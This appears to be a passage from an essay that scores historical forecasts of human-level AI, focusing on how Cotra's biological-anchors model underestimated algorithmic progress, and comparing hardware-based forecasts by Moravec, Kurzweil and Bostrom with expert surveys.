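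### Growth of 3.6 times a year or 10.7

Alexander relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in models like Cotra's with Epoch AI's estimates of what had happened since. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. On Epoch's figures it grew 10.7 times a year. The time needed to cross twelve orders of magnitude at a constant rate g is 12 / log₁₀ g:

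- At 3.6 times a year, 12 / 0.556 = 21.6, or about 22 years.
- At 10.7 times a year, 12 / 1.029 = 11.7, or about 12 years.

If growth is counted from 2020, the gap closes in about 2042 at the slower rate and in about 2032 at the faster one. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because growth in her model slows down. Companies can increase training spending quickly while it is small, but not once it is a noticeable share of the whole economy. A forecaster who extends today's 10.7 for another six years assumes that this limit won't slow growth before then.

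Over six years, effective compute would grow about 1.5 million times at Epoch's faster rate and about 2,200 times at Cotra's slower one. On Epoch's figures, developers are therefore about halfway across the gap, while Cotra expected them to be little more than a quarter of the way across by now.

Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra came fairly close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. Leaving out the growing length of training runs added a little to the error. But she assumed that better methods would make training 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch estimates 200%, which means three times as efficient. Her figure for algorithmic progress was therefore too low by a factor of about 2.3 a year (3 / 1.3). The whole error is a factor of about 3.0 a year (10.7 / 3.6), so algorithmic progress accounts for about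 three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra had warned readers about this number. Of the four main parts of her model, she wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained later image networks until they were as accurate as AlexNet. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet had, so the computing needed had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year.

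She then lowered this figure, for sensible reasons. Many researchers had worked directly on the image test, but nobody could work directly on the efficiency of a transformative model that did not exist. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. At 68% instead of 30%, the total growth rate would have been about 4.7 times a year, and the gap would have taken 18 years to close. So her adjustment explains about four of the ten years between the two calculations.

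The test itself explains part of the rest. Alexander cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with little compute. The most advanced models still had much more room for improvement.

The corrected rate is uncertain because the estimates Epoch has collected for pretraining vary widely. Alexander's review also gives 3.6 as both Cotra's total growth rate and Epoch's rate for computing alone, before algorithmic progress. This may be a coincidence, but if one figure is a mistake, the size of Cotra's error would change.

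Human-level AI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so he judged the forecast date of 2053 against what well-informed people now expect, which he describes as the late 2020s to the 2040s. In 2023, Tom Davidson had extended Cotra's model to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved her median to 2043. Crox found that Davidson's model gives 2030 when it uses Epoch's growth rates. This is good evidence that Cotra misjudged the growth rate, but it shows that her date was wrong only if her estimate of the requirement was about right, which nobody knows yet.

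### Whether a new paradigm has arrived

Yudkowsky expected new ideas about how to build minds to make calculations like Cotra's obsolete. Scott Alexander concludes in Astral Codex Ten that no such change had come by early 2026. The closest candidate is a jump in METR's time horizons around 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. He finds the jump interesting but much smaller than the shift Yudkowsky had in mind, because performance kept improving in measurable and fairly predictable ways.

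Whether the paradigm has changed depends largely on what counts as a paradigm. Training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers is a real change from predicting text, and it has produced many of the recent gains in mathematics and programming. But the networks are still mostly transformers, a design that was three years old when Cotra published. Training compute, the unit she used, can still be used to compare models.

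Alexander gives Yudkowsky more credit for a second argument, that the date would be earlier than the 2050s on either of two paths. Existing methods might succeed sooner than Cotra thought, and if they didn't, the many people searching for better ones would probably find one first. Alexander thinks events have followed the first path. The argument may turn out to be right, but it is hard to fault before 2050 because it covers both paths. Yudkowsky also offered no calculation that would have given 2030 rather than 2045.

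Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a more specific criticism that has held up well. He guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, although he wrote two years after her and had more data. He also pointed out that her model used single values for growth in algorithms and hardware instead of ranges. If she had allowed for algorithms improving by anything from 30% to 200% a year, it would have given a much higher probability to the 2030s.

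### The record so far

| Author | Year | Premise used | Date for hardware | Date for intelligence | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, in the press | 1958 | A network organises itself by learning | First machine in about a year | None | Machine late and far less capable than promised |
| Good | 1965 | A large network, well taught | None | By 2000, more likely than not | Missed |
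| Moravec | 1976 | Enough power makes the rest easier | 1986, for $1 million | Soon after the hardware | Hardware up to 18 years late; intelligence missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Brain estimate and price trend | Before 2010 for $10 million; 2030 for $1,000 | About 2038 | Hardware early; intelligence open |
| Moravec | 1998 | The same, with a higher brain estimate | 2020s, for $1,000 | Before 2050 | Hardware about right; intelligence open |
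| Bostrom | 1998 | Hardware, learning rules and neuroscience | 2004–2008 or 2015–2024 | Case for 2033; under 50% in 2008 | Hardware right; neuroscience missed; intelligence open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Hardware and a reverse-engineered brain | 2019, for $1,000 | 2029 | Hardware about 200 times short; intelligence open |
| Moravec | 2003–2004 | As in 1998 | About 2030, for $1,000 | Before 2050 | Hardware early; intelligence open |
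| Moravec | 2008 | As in 1998 | 2028–2038, for a typical PC | 2040 | Lizard-like robots of 2010 missed; intelligence open |
| Cotra | 2020 | Training compute from biological anchors | Same as for intelligence | 2053 (median) | Growth faster than assumed; intelligence open |

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that human-level AI already exists. If they are right, the open forecasts predicted it too late. Under the stricter definition used here, those forecasts remain open.

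### Three ways to get the date wrong

The simplest error is to assume that intelligence will arrive as soon as the hardware for it does. Moravec came close to this in 1976, when he expected human equivalence to be within reach once a million dollars bought enough processors. He made the error more plainly when he forecast lizard-like robots for 2010, which should have been possible with computers already on sale. The error always makes a forecast too early, because a machine can't show an ability before it has the hardware. Some readers made the same mistake when they read his forecast of a supercomputer by 2010 as a forecast of a thinking machine.

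Misjudging the software has made forecasts wrong in both directions. Good expected the 35 years left in the century to be enough to design and teach the machine, and Bostrom guessed that neuroscientists would supply the main principles in about 15 years. Both forecasts were too early because nobody yet had a method that worked, so there was no rate of progress to measure. By the time Cotra wrote, developers had a working method, and she had to guess how fast they would improve it. She guessed too low, which would make her forecast too late.

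The third error was in forecasting the growth of hardware. Moravec overestimated it in 1976 and somewhat underestimated it in 1988, and Kurzweil expected computers as powerful as a brain to become cheap too soon. These errors ranged from a few years to about 18 years, and they shrank as the record of prices grew longer. Cotra's hardware figures were good. Most of the growth she missed came from algorithms, so that error belongs with the errors about software.

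### Forecasts that did without the premise

In 1950 Turing made a forecast that rested mainly on programming. He thought that by about 2000 a computer with a memory of 10⁹ binary digits could fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes of conversation. He estimated that about sixty people, working steadily for fifty years, might write the program. That much memory, about 125 megabytes, was normal for a home computer in 2000. Machines reached this level of conversation about 25 years late, using neural networks that need far more memory and that nobody programmed line by line.

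In 1965, Simon expected machines to be capable of any human work within twenty years. He based this on programs that reasoned with symbols, and he thought neither the brain's computing power nor a bigger network was necessary. His deadline passed in 1985, so he was wrong by at least 41 years. Good, who made his forecast in the same year but favored a network, was wrong by at least 26. Moravec's 1976 forecast was about as inaccurate as Simon's. In this small sample, accepting the premise made little difference to the accuracy of forecasts made before the 1980s.

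In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a much larger sample of 95 forecasts that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Experts' forecasts did not differ clearly from those of amateurs, and forecasts that had already failed looked much like those still open. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that such dates deserve little trust. Their findings suggest that many people choose a date that feels close enough to be interesting but is far enough away that they won't soon be proved wrong.

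Forecasters who used hardware trends after 1980 mostly looked further ahead. Moravec looked 50 years ahead in 1988, Bostrom 35, Kurzweil 30 and Cotra 33. The premise may have helped here, since someone who has to calculate when the hardware will be affordable can't easily choose ten years because it sounds exciting. But three of the four are suspiciously near 30, and the forecast Moravec made in 2008 looked 32 years ahead. An old joke among forecasters, credited to the writer Charles Platt, is that strong AI is always thirty years away. Estimates of how much computing the brain does differ so much that a forecaster can probably pick one, perhaps without noticing, to support almost any date within a few decades.

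Surveyed AI researchers mostly don't base their forecasts on the brain, so their answers can be compared with forecasts that do. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach the level of an adult human. Most of their answers were divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The 20-year forecast was wrong, and the 50-year forecast set a deadline of 2022. According to Moravec, many experienced AI researchers in the 1990s scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within decades and thought a few centuries more believable.

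Later surveys asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of human-level AI. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and got a median of 2040. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked larger groups of AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 2023 group also gave a date of 2116 for the automation of every occupation, which is hard to reconcile with 2047 because occupations are made up of tasks. Survey results can therefore depend on the wording of the question as much as hardware forecasts depend on the estimate of the brain's computing power.

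In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in mainly non-physical jobs. The median forecast was 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. Experts therefore do not generally share Alexander's view that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. But the institute has warned that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert seems to underestimate progress substantially.

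Cotra's forecast of 2053 was earlier than the researchers' forecasts in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, her forecast will have been late but closer than theirs, and Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates will look remarkably good for their time. If it takes until the 2060s, the surveys will have been closer than all three. The forecasts we can already score give no sign that the premise made people worse at forecasting. They show that forecasters could predict the price of computing fairly well, but neither the premise nor expert opinion let them predict when someone would find a method that could use that computing.
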